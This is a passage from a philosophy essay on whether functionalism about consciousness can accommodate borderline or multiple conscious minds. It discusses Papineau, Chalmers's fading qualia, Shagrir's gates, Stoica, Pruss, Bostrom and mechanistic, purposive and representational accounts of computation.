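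Papineau's argument that there is no fact about whether the doppelganger hurts rests on a theory of phenomenal concepts, not on our inability to discover such a fact. We form these concepts by having or imagining an experience and thinking of it as "that experience". He thinks such a concept refers to whatever it tracks in human beings. It tracks P and S equally well, so nothing about the concept makes it refer to one rather than the other. He attributes the feeling that there must be a further fact to the habit of thinking of pain as something beyond P and S, and a materialist shouldn't believe in any such thing.

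*The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about animals. It argues that our concepts of experience come from our own case, and that how we use them doesn't settle whether they apply to creatures whose states resemble ours only to some degree. We could stipulate how much resemblance is enough, but until we do, there is no fact of the matter.

*Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts*, by Antony, raises problems for Papineau's view. José Luis Bermúdez also objects that Papineau contradicts himself. If pain is identical to a material property, then "pain" refers to that property, yet Papineau denies that "pain" definitely refers to any material property.

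In *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, Mole answers Bermúdez with the example of a multinational that buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere. There may be no fact about whether the new beer is still Jones's beer, and so none about which property "Jones's beer" referred to before the sale. But a drinker who pointed at a pint before the sale and called it Jones's beer was still right. A supervaluationist can say that the phrase refers to a property, because this is true on every way of making the phrase precise, even though there is no particular property to which it definitely refers. "Pain" could refer in the same way.

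This removes the contradiction, but Papineau's theory of reference is still open to doubt. Some philosophers think words tend to refer to the more natural of the available properties, even when usage doesn't decide between them. Schwitzgebel suggests that something like this let people refer to life long before they understood it. If one of P and S is more natural than the other, "pain" may refer to it after all.

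Functionalists also have reason to hesitate before borrowing Papineau's reply, because if S is a computational property, the reply prevents functionalism from being definitely true. It rejects the determinacy premise, but it also implies that there is no fact about whether pain is a computational property. The doppelganger implements the computation perfectly and still isn't definitely in pain. A functionalist might adopt only part of the account and say that our concepts leave open *which* computation consciousness is, but not *whether* it is one. They would then have to explain why our concepts exclude P but don't determine which of the rival computations is consciousness.

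### Denying that there is phenomenal consciousness

Illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. As Brown and Papineau explain in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, illusionists believe that everything is physical and that our concept of consciousness requires features that nothing physical could have.

Strictly speaking, illusionism makes the determinacy premise true, because if nothing is conscious, every system is definitely not conscious. It also makes functionalism about phenomenal consciousness false if anything implements the computation that functionalists consider sufficient for it. But the illusionist can be a functionalist about something else, such as quasi-consciousness or whatever makes us believe that we have phenomenal consciousness. This other property can have borderline cases like any other psychological property, and the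 illusionist can treat the conviction that experience must be all-or-nothing as part of the illusion. The argument therefore doesn't threaten this kind of functionalism, although anyone who is certain that they feel pain will find illusionism very hard to accept.

*Qualia and vagueness* (Everett 1996) argues that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, do not exist, because they would have to be essentially vague and nothing can be. The usual answers to the sorites paradox distinguish how things definitely are from how they appear to us. Everett thinks this distinction can't be drawn for qualia, because how they appear is how they are. Someone who believes in borderline consciousness should question this last step, because if there is no fact about whether a state is an experience, there is also no fact about whether it appears to its subject in any way.

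Brown and Papineau think that the dispute over illusionism has no right answer. They compare it to two cases from the history of science. When physicists discovered that heat isn't a fluid, they concluded that caloric, the supposed heat fluid, didn't exist. When astronomers discovered that stars aren't fixed to celestial spheres, they still said that stars existed and rejected only the spheres. Brown and Papineau argue that the earlier use of "caloric" and "star" allowed either choice, and that our use of "conscious" does too. We can say that conscious states are physical states or that no conscious states exist, and the two sides agree about everything else.

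If everything is physical, there seems to be no fact about whether even a wide-awake person is conscious, because that person counts as conscious on one permissible use of the word but not on the other. The determinacy premise would then fail in the easiest cases as well as the hard ones. But this does little to explain borderline implementers, because one use of the word applies to nothing and the other leaves open where consciousness stops.

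### Toothache or warmth?

Accepting borderline consciousness directly answers the vagueness version of the argument, but only if the borderline cases of implementation are also borderline cases of consciousness. If an ordinary, wide-awake person were only a borderline implementer, the contradiction would return, because that person is definitely conscious. Functionalists can probably avoid this by choosing a computation that ordinary brains clearly implement and a standard of reliability that they clearly meet.

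The plurality version is harder to answer. The brain in the earlier example fully meets the conditions for both toothache and a pleasant warmth, whereas a turquoise object is only halfway between blue and green. The gradual physical basis of consciousness therefore gives us no reason to expect indeterminacy in the brain's case. Schwitzgebel himself argues only for indeterminacy along a continuum.

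Even a clearly conscious person may, in minor ways, be in a state where there is no fact about what they feel. If an experimenter flashes an image for 200 milliseconds and then covers it with another pattern, most people consciously see the image. At 30 milliseconds, on the standard view, they ordinarily don't. In between, people are often unsure whether there was an image. Schwitzgebel suggests that some of these images may be borderline experienced, even though the viewer is definitely conscious of other things. The hum of a refrigerator that nobody is attending to might be another example.

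Such experiences are at the edge of awareness, where we don't expect much certainty. A bad toothache is not.

Papineau's examples look closer to the plurality version, because they involve two properties that are both clearly present. But Papineau holds that the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does", and that only our words for its feelings are indeterminate. So on his view there is still a definite fact about what the experience is like, which the plurality version needs. (This is hard to reconcile with his claim that there may be no fact about whether the doppelganger is conscious at all.) Human toothaches are also among the examples that give "pain" its meaning, so his account provides no reason to doubt that a person with toothache is in pain.

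A functionalist could still say that there is no fact about which of the two feelings the person has. Supervaluationism makes this consistent with the person knowing what they feel. They know it whichever computation we choose, so it is true that they know it, even though there is no fact about what they feel. But the sufferer is sure that it *hurts*, and that is false on one of the two choices.

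We might be less confident about a strange machine, or about how many subjects it contains. In his 2026 essay, Schwitzgebel imagines a system with overlapping workspaces, in which a view of trees is unified with a feeling of dampness, and the dampness with a memory, but the trees are not unified with the memory. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that our inability to imagine being an indeterminate number of subjects is no evidence that such subjects are impossible. This is a fair reply to an objection from imagination, but it doesn't apply to the person with toothache, who isn't relying on imagination. For an ordinary brain that implemented both computations, the functionalist would do better to say that both feelings definitely occur, or to find a reason why one of the computations doesn't count.

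### The cost to functionalism's best argument

Even where the reply works, it creates problems. If a fetus or a machine is borderline conscious, no discovery will settle whether it is conscious, and some moral questions about how to treat it may have no answer either. Functionalists face a further problem, because their opponents can use borderline consciousness to resist one of the main arguments for functionalism.

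That argument comes from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995). In it, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has exactly the same functional organisation as Dave but is made of silicon chips. Suppose that Robot has no experience, and that we replace Dave's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, until he is a duplicate of Robot. What happens to Dave's experience along the way?

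If Robot is not conscious, Dave's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade as chips replace his neurons. Chalmers finds the first option incredible, since experience would go from vivid to nothing when a single chip goes in, which would mean an arbitrary break in the laws of nature. If experience fades instead, then Joe, who is halfway through the series of replacements, sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe works exactly as Dave does, so he insists that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud. He is rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this almost as hard to believe, and concludes that Robot must be conscious.

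Mogensen describes the series differently. Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of *brain* activity involving large parts of the brain working together. The pattern stays the same from Dave to Robot, but the material changes, so it becomes unclear whether the thing with the pattern still counts as a brain. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, there is no fact about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but Joe definitely doesn't have a duller one.

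| Stage | Dave's vivid experience? | Some other experience? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few neurons replaced | Definitely | Definitely not | Definitely |
| Joe, in the middle | No definite fact | Definitely not | No definite fact |
| Robot | Definitely not | Definitely not | Definitely not |

On this description, nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about their own experience, and we cannot truly say of any particular chip that it switched consciousness off. A supervaluationist must still accept the odd claim that *some* chip made the difference, even though this is not true of any particular chip.

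Epistemicists have to go further and accept that one particular chip makes the difference, even if we can't know which. Mogensen thinks they can accept this without embarrassment. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing fades, but the sentence describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as it can be read. Likewise, whatever carries Dave's experience could deteriorate while the experience continues to represent the same bright colours, until it suddenly represents nothing.

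The harder problem for Mogensen is the order of replacement. Suppose we replace only the neurons that carry visual information. If experience is brain activity, we might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would still claim to see the game, so he would again be badly wrong about his experience. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of holism, on which each part of the brain's overall pattern produces experiences only as part of that whole. Joe then has either the entire experience or none, or there is no fact about which. Surprisingly, on this view, putting chips in Joe's visual system can make it indeterminate whether he *hears* anything, even though his auditory neurons are untouched.

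Mogensen grants that holism is controversial, but notes that Chalmers accepts a version of it, with caveats. Holism also helps explain why a person's experiences at any one time seem to form a single whole. Some people reject holism because they think activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity may not be available for the person to report, which makes it easier to believe that people can be wrong about what they experience, and Chalmers's argument depends on their usually being right.

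A functionalist can reject Mogensen's description of the series, because every system from Dave to Robot clearly implements the same computation and so, on the functionalist's view, is definitely conscious. But the fading qualia argument is meant to persuade people who aren't already functionalists. Anyone who accepts borderline consciousness has to argue against the holism to rule out Mogensen's alternative, because they can no longer insist that Joe must be either definitely conscious or definitely not.

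## Could one system have several minds at once?

If a brain carried out one computation sufficient for toothache and another sufficient for a pleasant warmth, functionalists could say that it has both feelings, in two different minds, and that each feeling is definite. The case would be a problem for them only if the brain had to have just one of the feelings. This reply blocks the plurality version's inference from "this brain carries out several computations" to "there is no fact about which experience it has". Asking which feeling the brain has is like asking for the age of a pair of sisters, because it assumes a single answer when each sister has a definite age of her own.

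A critic who insists that only one of the two experiences can occur derives a contradiction, not an indeterminate experience. The argument therefore depends on whether one physical system could have several minds.

*The Algebraic View of Computation* (2017) suggests a simple way that one system could have several minds. Suppose a mind needs at least *n* states. There are *n*ⁿ ways to assign a next state to each of *n* states (27 if *n* is 3), and together they form the full transformation semigroup. Different minds would correspond to different parts of this semigroup, so a physical system that implemented all of it might be able to implement several. But it might not implement them at the same time, just as a laptop can run any of a thousand programs without running them all at once. Shagrir's gates, which compute different functions depending on how we group their voltages, are a more serious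 problem for computational functionalism because both computations happen in a single run.

### Shagrir's three challenges

Shagrir imagines a system that implements the same program twice, in two different states, because of how its voltages are grouped. One of its minds experiences the ball in front of it as wholly red, and the other experiences the same ball as wholly blue. Neither mind has a contradictory experience, since neither need be aware of what the other sees. *Can a brain possess two minds* uses such cases to raise three challenges to Chalmers.

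One challenge is how anyone could know about the extra minds, which Shagrir describes as "deluded and epiphenomenal". If the ball is red, the mind that sees blue is deluded. It also seems to be epiphenomenal, meaning that it makes no difference to what happens, because the body still calls the ball red. Nobody watching from outside could discover such a mind, and it's hard to see how anyone could be sure they aren't one.

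This is uncomfortable, but we can't rule out being deluded on most other theories of mind either. And the possibility of a machine built from special gates gives us little reason to think that our own brains are like that. The word "epiphenomenal" also seems too strong. The same voltages underlie both minds, so if the red-seeing mind moves the hand through them, the blue-seeing mind apparently does too, though its experiences don't fit the body's behaviour in a sensible way.

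Another challenge is whether the mental still depends on the physical. The usual assumption is that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Two minds in one system don't strictly violate this assumption, because an exact physical copy of the system would contain the same two minds. Shagrir argues, more carefully, that the assumption no longer describes a relation of *dependence*. If experience depends on physical facts, some physical difference should explain why one mind sees red and the other blue, yet they share every voltage. A functionalist can answer that a 3-volt signal has two relevant physical properties, being above 2.5 volts and being below 5. One mind's experience depends on which signals are above 2.5 volts, and the other's on which are above 5.

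The remaining challenge is to Chalmers's hope that computation could be a foundation for studying the mind, with researchers explaining what people think and do by finding the computation that their brains implement. If a brain implements several computations, researchers also have to know which one explains thought and behaviour, and they can't learn that from a theory of implementation. A functionalist about consciousness could accept this and say that the other computations come with experiences that psychologists have no reason to mention. But the success of computational psychology would then be weaker evidence for functionalism about consciousness, since it would support only the claim that *one* of the brain's computations explains behaviour.

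Chalmers's reply, *The Varieties of Computation*, appeared in the same journal as Shagrir's paper. He had already accepted in 1996 that a piece of matter can have "more than one mind", and gave the example of a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs. The possibility didn't much trouble him, and his example gives no reason for concern, because two programs on one computer normally use different parts of its memory or take turns on its processor. It's therefore easy to say which physical events belong to which mind. But the example doesn't show that we should be equally relaxed about two minds that share every physical event.

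### Stoica's disordered minds

The physicist Cristinel Stoica thinks the several-minds reply leads to a prediction that each of us can see is false. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) first argues that a computer carries out an enormous number of computations at once.

Stoica's example is a program that checks whether two friends have divided some coins equally. They have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin. The program adds the value of one friend's coins and subtracts the value of the other's, so a result of 0 means the division is fair. Stoica runs it only on the division that gives everything to one friend, and the result is 60. Now suppose we relabel the computer's states so that the same input stands for a division in which the other friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin. We then have to relabel the output too, by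 subtracting twice the value of the coins that changed hands, which gives 60 − 2 × 30 = 0. Under the new labels, the computer has checked a fair division.

Stoica proves that such relabellings exist for any program if the computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never repeats a reading. Each possible input then starts its own series of states. No two series share a state, so we can swap the labels of any two from start to finish. Under the new labels, the computer still follows the program's rules for every input, including those it never receives, so the relabelling passes the counterfactual test. Stoica infers that if minds are computations, a brain that supports one mind also supports minds with every other possible set of memories and beliefs.

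Most of those minds would have incoherent worldviews. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldview consists of 20 beliefs, each of which either fits with the rest or clashes with them. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, only 211, or about one in 5,000, have two clashes or fewer. A mostly coherent worldview is therefore very unlikely if functionalism is true, but expected if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began by thinking functionalism was as likely to be true as false, and who finds their own worldview mostly coherent, should lower its probability to about 0.0002. Stoica's figure for a system as large as a brain is far smaller.

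One objection is that disordered minds wouldn't survive, or wouldn't be able to follow the argument. Stoica replies that only the organism has to survive, and that its disordered minds survive with it. Most minds that remember reading the argument would still be disordered about other things.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that all these minds are equally likely to be one's own. Stoica argues from symmetry that nothing favours one mind over the rest, because a relabelling can turn any of them into any other while preserving the transitions between states. But the relabelling has to preserve only the transitions. It can scramble which physical parts affect which others, and it can be far more complicated than the ordinary labelling. A functionalist may think these differences determine which minds exist at all. In the coin example, the new output labels include the coins' values,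 and assigning those labels involves working out the new sum, so it's doubtful that the computer calculated that sum.

Chalmers requires the parts of a computation to correspond to separate physical parts, which would probably exclude most of the disordered minds. Stoica rejects this requirement because a universal computer can simulate machines with very different structures from its own. That argument seems hasty, because a computer that simulates another machine usually stores the state of each simulated part in memory and updates it according to that part's rules. The simulated structure is therefore present, though arranged differently.

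Even someone who accepts every relabelling has to decide whether to count relabellings or minds. Many relabellings lead to the same mind, so the two counts may give different odds. A brain whose states vary continuously has infinitely many of both, so Stoica has to divide its states into distinguishable ones before calculating the odds.

A disordered mind might also wrongly believe that it is coherent, which weakens the evidence. If a quarter of the disordered minds had that belief, then having it oneself would lower the probability of functionalism only from a half to a fifth. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that every mapping gives rise to a mind, but a minor one for someone who accepts only the occasional second mind that Shagrir's gates might produce.

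### When does one mind become two?

A functionalist who accepts a few extra minds still needs a way to count them. Pruss argues that, on functionalism, copying a person should result in three minds. He imagines two identical brains that are far apart and in exactly the same states. He pairs each part of one brain with the matching part of the other and treats each pair as a single part. A pair is in a given state if both its members are, and it counts as broken if their states differ. As long as the two brains' states keep matching, the system of pairs follows the same rules as either brain, so a functionalist seems to have to count it as a third mind.

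To answer the objection that the pairs aren't real parts of anything, Pruss adds a crowd of watchers, one for each pair, who would blow up both brains if the members of a pair ever differed. They never differ, so the watchers never act, but the whole system now has a real way of breaking. Pruss thinks it is absurd that merely adding watchers could turn two minds into three. Functionalists who already accept several minds in one system could accept the third too, but then copying a person in pain would add two pains to the world instead of one.

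Pruss admits that the argument applies only to deterministic parts. If each part makes the correct transition 99 times in 100, and the two brains' errors are independent, both members of a pair make the correct transition only about 98 times in 100. The pairs then follow slightly different rules from the brains. But to use this reply, a functionalist would have to say that *every* possible conscious mind has some randomness in it.

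Pruss also goes in the other direction, from one mind to two. He imagines doubling every chip and wire in a conscious electronic brain, with one copy red and the other blue. Blobs of solder connect the copies, and we cut through them one at a time until the red and blue circuits are separate. There is one mind at the start and apparently two at the end, but any particular number of cuts seems an arbitrary point for the second to appear. Pruss doesn't think it helps to say that there's no definite number of minds in between. The extra mind would have the same sophisticated thoughts about general relativity as the original, so it can't be the kind of half-formed mind we might expect somewhere between flowers and humans.

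This last point is less convincing than the rest, because whether the thoughts are sophisticated is a separate question from whether there are two sets of them. The second question could lack an answer even if the first has one.

The cut is simpler in a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single stream misses the cup. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet lengthwise into every pipe and gate, splitting each stream in two. Both halves continue the same computation, and food colouring poured into one would never reach the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet.

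If each run of the program has its own mind, the button doubles the number of minds without adding any matter. One could avoid this result by saying that identical computations share one mind. But if we then change one half very slightly, a second mind has to appear immediately, once the difference passes some threshold, or by degrees. The first two options still allow a tiny change to produce a whole new mind.

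The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two identical brains have two experiences. If they shared one experience, copying a brain in severe pain would not be wrong, since it would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere, so on this view nobody could ever cause new pain.

Bostrom uses a copper wire in a conscious computer to find the point at which one experience becomes two. He first imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation there, and finally moves the two halves far apart. The imaginary plane changes nothing, and the halves already work independently before they are moved apart, so the second experience must begin when the insulation is added. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would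 have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards it couldn't. The number of minds therefore depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, as implementation does on the counterfactual account.

### Fractions of an experience

Insulation can also be incomplete. If some components are perfectly insulated and the others not at all, Bostrom thinks that part of the experience is fully duplicated. The case is stranger if the insulation leaks slightly in every component, so that signals sometimes get across. The two halves are then partly independent throughout, and we can't say that any particular part of the experience has been copied. Bostrom asks whether there are 1.78 experiences in this case, or whether it is indeterminate if there is one or two.

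Bostrom finds the same puzzle in a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each of its AND gates has a 99 per cent probability of giving the right output, and that in one run they all happen to give the right output every time. Then suppose the same happens in a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, until the gates' outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. The first computer implements the program and the last does not, though both go through the same steps. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary for the experience to vanish at an exact level of reliability. He suggests that the quantity of experience shrinks while its quality stays the same. A machine with 0.85 of a toothache would have a toothache that felt exactly like a whole one, but less of that experience would exist.

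Bostrom doesn't give a formula for the quantity. A simple one would be 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the probability that a gate gives the right output. This is 1 for perfect gates and 0 for gates that choose between 0 and 1 at random. But the square of 2*r* − 1 has the same values in those two cases and also changes smoothly between them.

| Probability of the right output | Quantity, using 2*r* − 1 | Quantity, using the square |
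|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.865 |
| 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two separate computers have equally lucky runs of the same program, one with gates that are 96.5 per cent reliable and the other with gates that are 92.5 per cent reliable. The first formula gives a total of 1.78 toothaches, and the second gives about 1.59. The quantity of a toothache makes no difference to what it is like, so we can't choose between the formulas by asking what the toothaches are like. The idea of computation doesn't favour either formula. So counting in fractions may just replace indeterminacy about whether a machine is in pain with indeterminacy about how much pain it has.

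For a functionalist, that could still be progress. The determinacy premise is about whether there is an experience and what it is like, and on either formula every machine in the series except the last definitely has one. The premise isn't violated if there is no exact answer to how much experience a machine has. But the functionalist must then accept that gates only slightly better than chance are enough for a definite experience, as long as they are lucky.

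### Weighting the interpretations

Brian Tomasik, on the website *Reducing Suffering*, proposes that we consider every interpretation of a physical system and give more weight to the better ones. He is mainly interested in how much a system's welfare matters. His formula multiplies the moral value of each computation by the weight of the interpretation under which the system performs it, then adds the results. The weights for each system must sum to 1.

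Simpler interpretations could get more weight. If the shortest computer program that translates the physical states into the computation's states is *K* bits long, the weight might be proportional to 2 to the power of −*K*. Suppose the shortest program that finds toothache in a brain is 10 bits long, and the shortest that finds warmth is 12. Toothache then gets four times the weight of warmth, or 0.8 against 0.2. If the toothache has a value of −50 and the warmth a value of +30, the brain's overall value is −40 + 6 = −34. Someone who thought both minds fully existed would add the unweighted values and get −20.

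Reliability and counterfactual robustness could also raise the weight, although Tomasik doubts that robustness should be required. He finds it odd that deleting branches a program never reaches on a given input should make it less conscious. Maudlin's worry about idle brain connections is the same.

Tomasik also points out that a preference for simplicity favours very simple computations. Any process implements an automaton that moves once from one state to another, since we can call everything before some moment the first state and everything after it the second. This interpretation takes almost no description, so it gets a huge weight. He considers correcting the bias by also giving weight to interpretations that predict the system's physical behaviour in detail. But given enough data, the best interpretation might then be the laws of physics, and functionalists want something more general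 than that.

Weights could also help against Stoica's argument if we treated them as the chances of being each mind. Suppose that scrambling a mind's memories takes a 100-bit key. If we count only the key, each scrambled interpretation gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ordinary one's weight, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ keys, so together the scrambled interpretations weigh as much as the ordinary one. We also have to describe how to apply a key, however, and if that takes 20 bits, their combined weight falls to about a millionth of the ordinary one's. But the number of bits depends on the language we use for the description, and nothing in the brain determines which language to use.

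Tomasik can accept this because he doesn't believe there is a deep fact about which systems are conscious. On his view, we attribute consciousness to physical systems, and the weights partly reflect what we decide to care about. A functionalist who wants every experience to be definite can't give that answer, because for them a weight of 0.2 has to measure something real, such as an amount of experience. It then matters that we have no principled way to choose the scale.

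### Borderline implementers

Allowing several minds in one system doesn't help with a worn-out machine that only partly meets the conditions for implementing a single computation. If there's no fact about whether it carries out the computation for toothache, we can't settle the matter by finding other minds in the same machine.

A functionalist might respond to the vagueness by allowing several minds in one system. "Reliable enough" covers many exact standards, such as getting 90 or 99 per cent of operations right, and a worn machine definitely meets some of these and definitely fails others. Perhaps meeting any one of them is enough for an experience. But then the most lenient standard decides which machines are conscious, and the functionalist has to say exactly how lenient it is.

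Bostrom's quantities of experience work better here, because they let experience shrink gradually as reliability falls instead of ending at some threshold. They don't help when the doubt is whether the program is the right kind, as with the brain whose neurons fail one at a time, because that brain may stay reliable throughout. The functionalist would need a second scale for how close a program is to being a mind's program.

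Bostrom leaves open another description of the unreliable computer. We could say that it is indeterminate whether the computer implements the program, and treat fractions of a mind as a more exact concept that we might adopt because our present one is too imprecise. On that description, there is no definite fact about whether the computer has a mind in the ordinary sense, which contradicts the determinacy premise.

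## Can mechanism, purpose or meaning settle which computation counts?

A functionalist who doesn't want to find several minds in one brain can say that only one of the brain's computations counts. Since the brain's pattern of causes and effects may fit more than one computation, something else has to determine which one counts. Philosophers have proposed the system's organisation as a mechanism, its purpose, what its states represent, and how integrated its parts are. Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges is a good test of these proposals. It computes AND if we group the middle voltages with the low ones and OR if we group them with the high ones.

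### Mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini developed the best-known mechanistic account of computation. *Implementing artificial consciousness* (Dung and Kersten, 2024) summarises it as three conditions. A computing system must be a mechanism with a function, meaning that its parts work together to do something they can fail at. It must compute at least one mathematical function. It must also work on features that other materials could share. The timing of a neuron's spikes qualifies because a silicon circuit could have the same timing, but the opening of ion channels does not. A stomach also has a function, but it doesn't count as a computer because that function depends on the particular chemistry of food.

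Dung and Kersten think this account provides a fact of the matter about whether a system computes. Even if it does, the plurality version concerns *which* computation the system carries out. Shagrir's gate has a purpose, and water pressures could replace its voltages. It computes at least one function whichever way the voltages are grouped, so it meets the account's conditions both as an AND gate and as an OR gate.

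Dung and Kersten derive two requirements for conscious machines from the account. The machine must have enough distinct states for the computation, as a transistor needs two stable states to serve as a logic gate. It must also have levels of organisation, so that the activity of its parts explains what the whole does. Dung and Kersten call these requirements "lightweight" because all ordinary computers meet them. The requirements also allow the gate to be read as either AND or OR, since it has more states than either function needs.

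Piccinini also has a principle that picks out a single computation. According to *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024), he thinks computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses every functional distinction among their inputs and outputs. Shagrir's gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage, so on this principle it computes a three-valued function rather than AND or OR.

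Fresco and his co-authors doubt that systems always perform their maximal task. The arithmetic unit of a computer's processor, for example, has more inputs than any one operation needs, because the extra inputs select the operation. The principle is also hard to apply to a brain. Many small chemical differences slightly change how neurons respond. If all of these differences count, two people will hardly ever perform the same computation. If only the functionally important ones count, we need some other way to identify them.

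*Computational Individuation* argues that relabelling 0 and 1 refutes any definition of computation by structure alone, although relabelling seems harmless compared with regrouping and Piccinini calls it "a purely observer-dependent maneuver". Swapping 0 and 1 throughout a system of AND, OR and NOT gates turns each AND into an OR and each OR into an AND, but leaves the overall structure the same. So 0 and 1 have the same structural role, and if a digit is nothing more than its structural role, there is only one digit.

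This argument seems too hasty. In a single gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high, high and low voltages have different roles, whatever we call them. Swapping high and low preserves the system's structure only if the system has a matching OR for every AND. Even then, two things can have the same role and still be distinct, like the ends of a plain stick.

The paper also shows the drawbacks of other ways to tell the digits apart. Dewhurst, another defender of the mechanistic account, distinguishes them by their physical states. On this view, a machine that uses slightly different voltages performs a different computation, which is a problem for a functionalist who wants to say that people and octopuses can share the same mental state, such as pain. Coelho Mollo groups voltages by how the device responds to them, so two devices with different voltage ranges can perform the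 same computation. Applied to Shagrir's gate, this would presumably give three groups, the same answer as Piccinini's.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object to the whole mechanistic approach. They consider the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that a computational model explains a system only if it maps onto the system's actual mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto argue that this rules out bad descriptions but leaves more than one good one, because somebody still has to choose where the system ends, which physical states to group together, and which abstract states they correspond to.

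Bishop and Nasuto's own example is a gate with two voltages that computes AND or OR depending on how the voltages are labelled, so Piccinini can dismiss it as relabelling. Shagrir's gate supports their argument better, because its AND and OR descriptions map equally well onto the same wires and voltages. But Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion that computation depends on an observer doesn't follow, since the gate may compute both functions.

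### What the system is for

If an engineer installs Shagrir's gate to sound an alarm only when two sensors both read high, it seems natural to say the gate is there to compute AND. Fresco and his co-authors extend this idea to living things, using purposes that come from evolution. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is the heart's purpose.

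They imagine a plankton with two light sensors, each of which distinguishes no light, dim light and bright light. The animal drifts if both sensors are dark, swims upward if both are bright, and otherwise moves sideways. This is the same three-valued pattern as in Shagrir's gate. If the pattern evolved because swimming upward in bright light brought the animal to food near the surface, the important distinction is between upward movement and everything else, and the animal computes AND. But if it evolved because any movement took the animal away from competitors, the important distinction is between drifting and everything else, and the animal computes OR.

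Fresco and colleagues would first examine the system itself and then its immediate effects. They would consider more distant effects, in the animal's wider surroundings, only if several computations still fit.

Bishop and Nasuto deny that natural selection can settle which computation counts, since it favours useful mechanisms without assigning them a computational description. Their claim is too strong if only one of the plankton's movements was ever useful, but it is more persuasive if sideways movement also helped, for example by letting the animal explore. In that case, evolution shaped all three responses, and the three-valued function is as good a candidate as AND for the computation being performed.

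A system can also have two purposes. Fresco and colleagues say that if one part of the plankton uses the AND pattern and another uses the OR pattern, and evolution has favoured both uses, the animal computes both functions. This is reasonable as a claim about computation, the subject of their paper, but a functionalist who applied it to consciousness would again be left with two minds in one system.

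The more serious problem is that purposes depend on history. Fresco and colleagues imagine two physically identical plankton. The part that uses the OR pattern evolved in the first, but came into existence by chance a moment ago in the second. They accept that only the first plankton computes OR, although the second may acquire that purpose if the part continues to be useful.

If this were true of consciousness, two people could be identical atom for atom and have different experiences because their ancestors differed. Shiller gives the example of a "Boltzmann brain", a brain that forms by chance in empty space. It might be an exact duplicate of yours as you enjoy a slice of apple pie, but on this view it would have no experience, because none of its parts would have a purpose. Shiller says that a copy of a laptop formed in the same way would perhaps not be running Windows, but finds this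 much easier to accept than the claim that the brain would have no experience.

Some philosophers accept that experience depends partly on things outside the body, so the duplicate is not a refutation. But an animal's surroundings can matter as well as its ancestry. Fresco and colleagues imagine that half of the plankton move to another continent, where they thrive without using the AND pattern. On their view, the migrants stop computing AND although nothing in their bodies has changed. If an experience consisted in that computation, an animal could lose the experience just by moving to a different environment.

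Purposes are also vague. Fresco and colleagues allow that an unused purpose may disappear over enough generations, and that a new part may gradually acquire one. There is presumably no exact point at which the old purpose ends or the new one begins. If consciousness depends on purpose, some animals in these transitions will be borderline conscious. So a functionalist who uses purpose to answer the plurality version of the argument gives the vagueness version another source of borderline cases.

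### What the states represent

Shagrir holds that implementation doesn't depend on meaning, but a system's computational identity does. Suppose the gate controls a robotic arm. If every output above 2.5 volts means "move", the gate computes OR, and if only outputs above 5 volts mean "move", it computes AND. Meaning therefore picks out a single computation, provided that something determines what the voltages mean.

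Purely mathematical meanings can't settle which computation counts, because they are themselves indeterminate, as Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. To settle it, the voltages have to represent something in the world, such as movement.

A laptop's user can supply the meaning of its states. Percy argues that this doesn't help with consciousness, because the user's ability to give things meaning comes from their conscious perspective, which is what the functionalist set out to explain. A functionalist could reply that an unconscious interpreter could supply the meaning instead. But that interpreter's states would need meanings too, and another interpreter would have to supply them.

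If your experience depended on how someone else interpreted your brain, that person could change or end it by changing their interpretation. Hemmo and Shenker raise a similar worry about what would happen to your experience if your observer were replaced or disappeared. Shagrir seems to agree that brains are different from laptops. Percy quotes his remark that the content of the brain's computations is presumably "not defined by the interpretation of an external observer".

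Theories of meaning that don't depend on an observer usually appeal to causes or to evolution. On causal theories, certain neurons represent red because red things normally make them fire. On evolutionary theories, they represent red because using them to stand for red helped the animal's ancestors survive. Both make meaning depend on the world outside the brain, so the Boltzmann brain, whose neurons have never responded to anything red, represents nothing. The word "normally" in the causal account is also vague, since neurons can track a colour more or less reliably.

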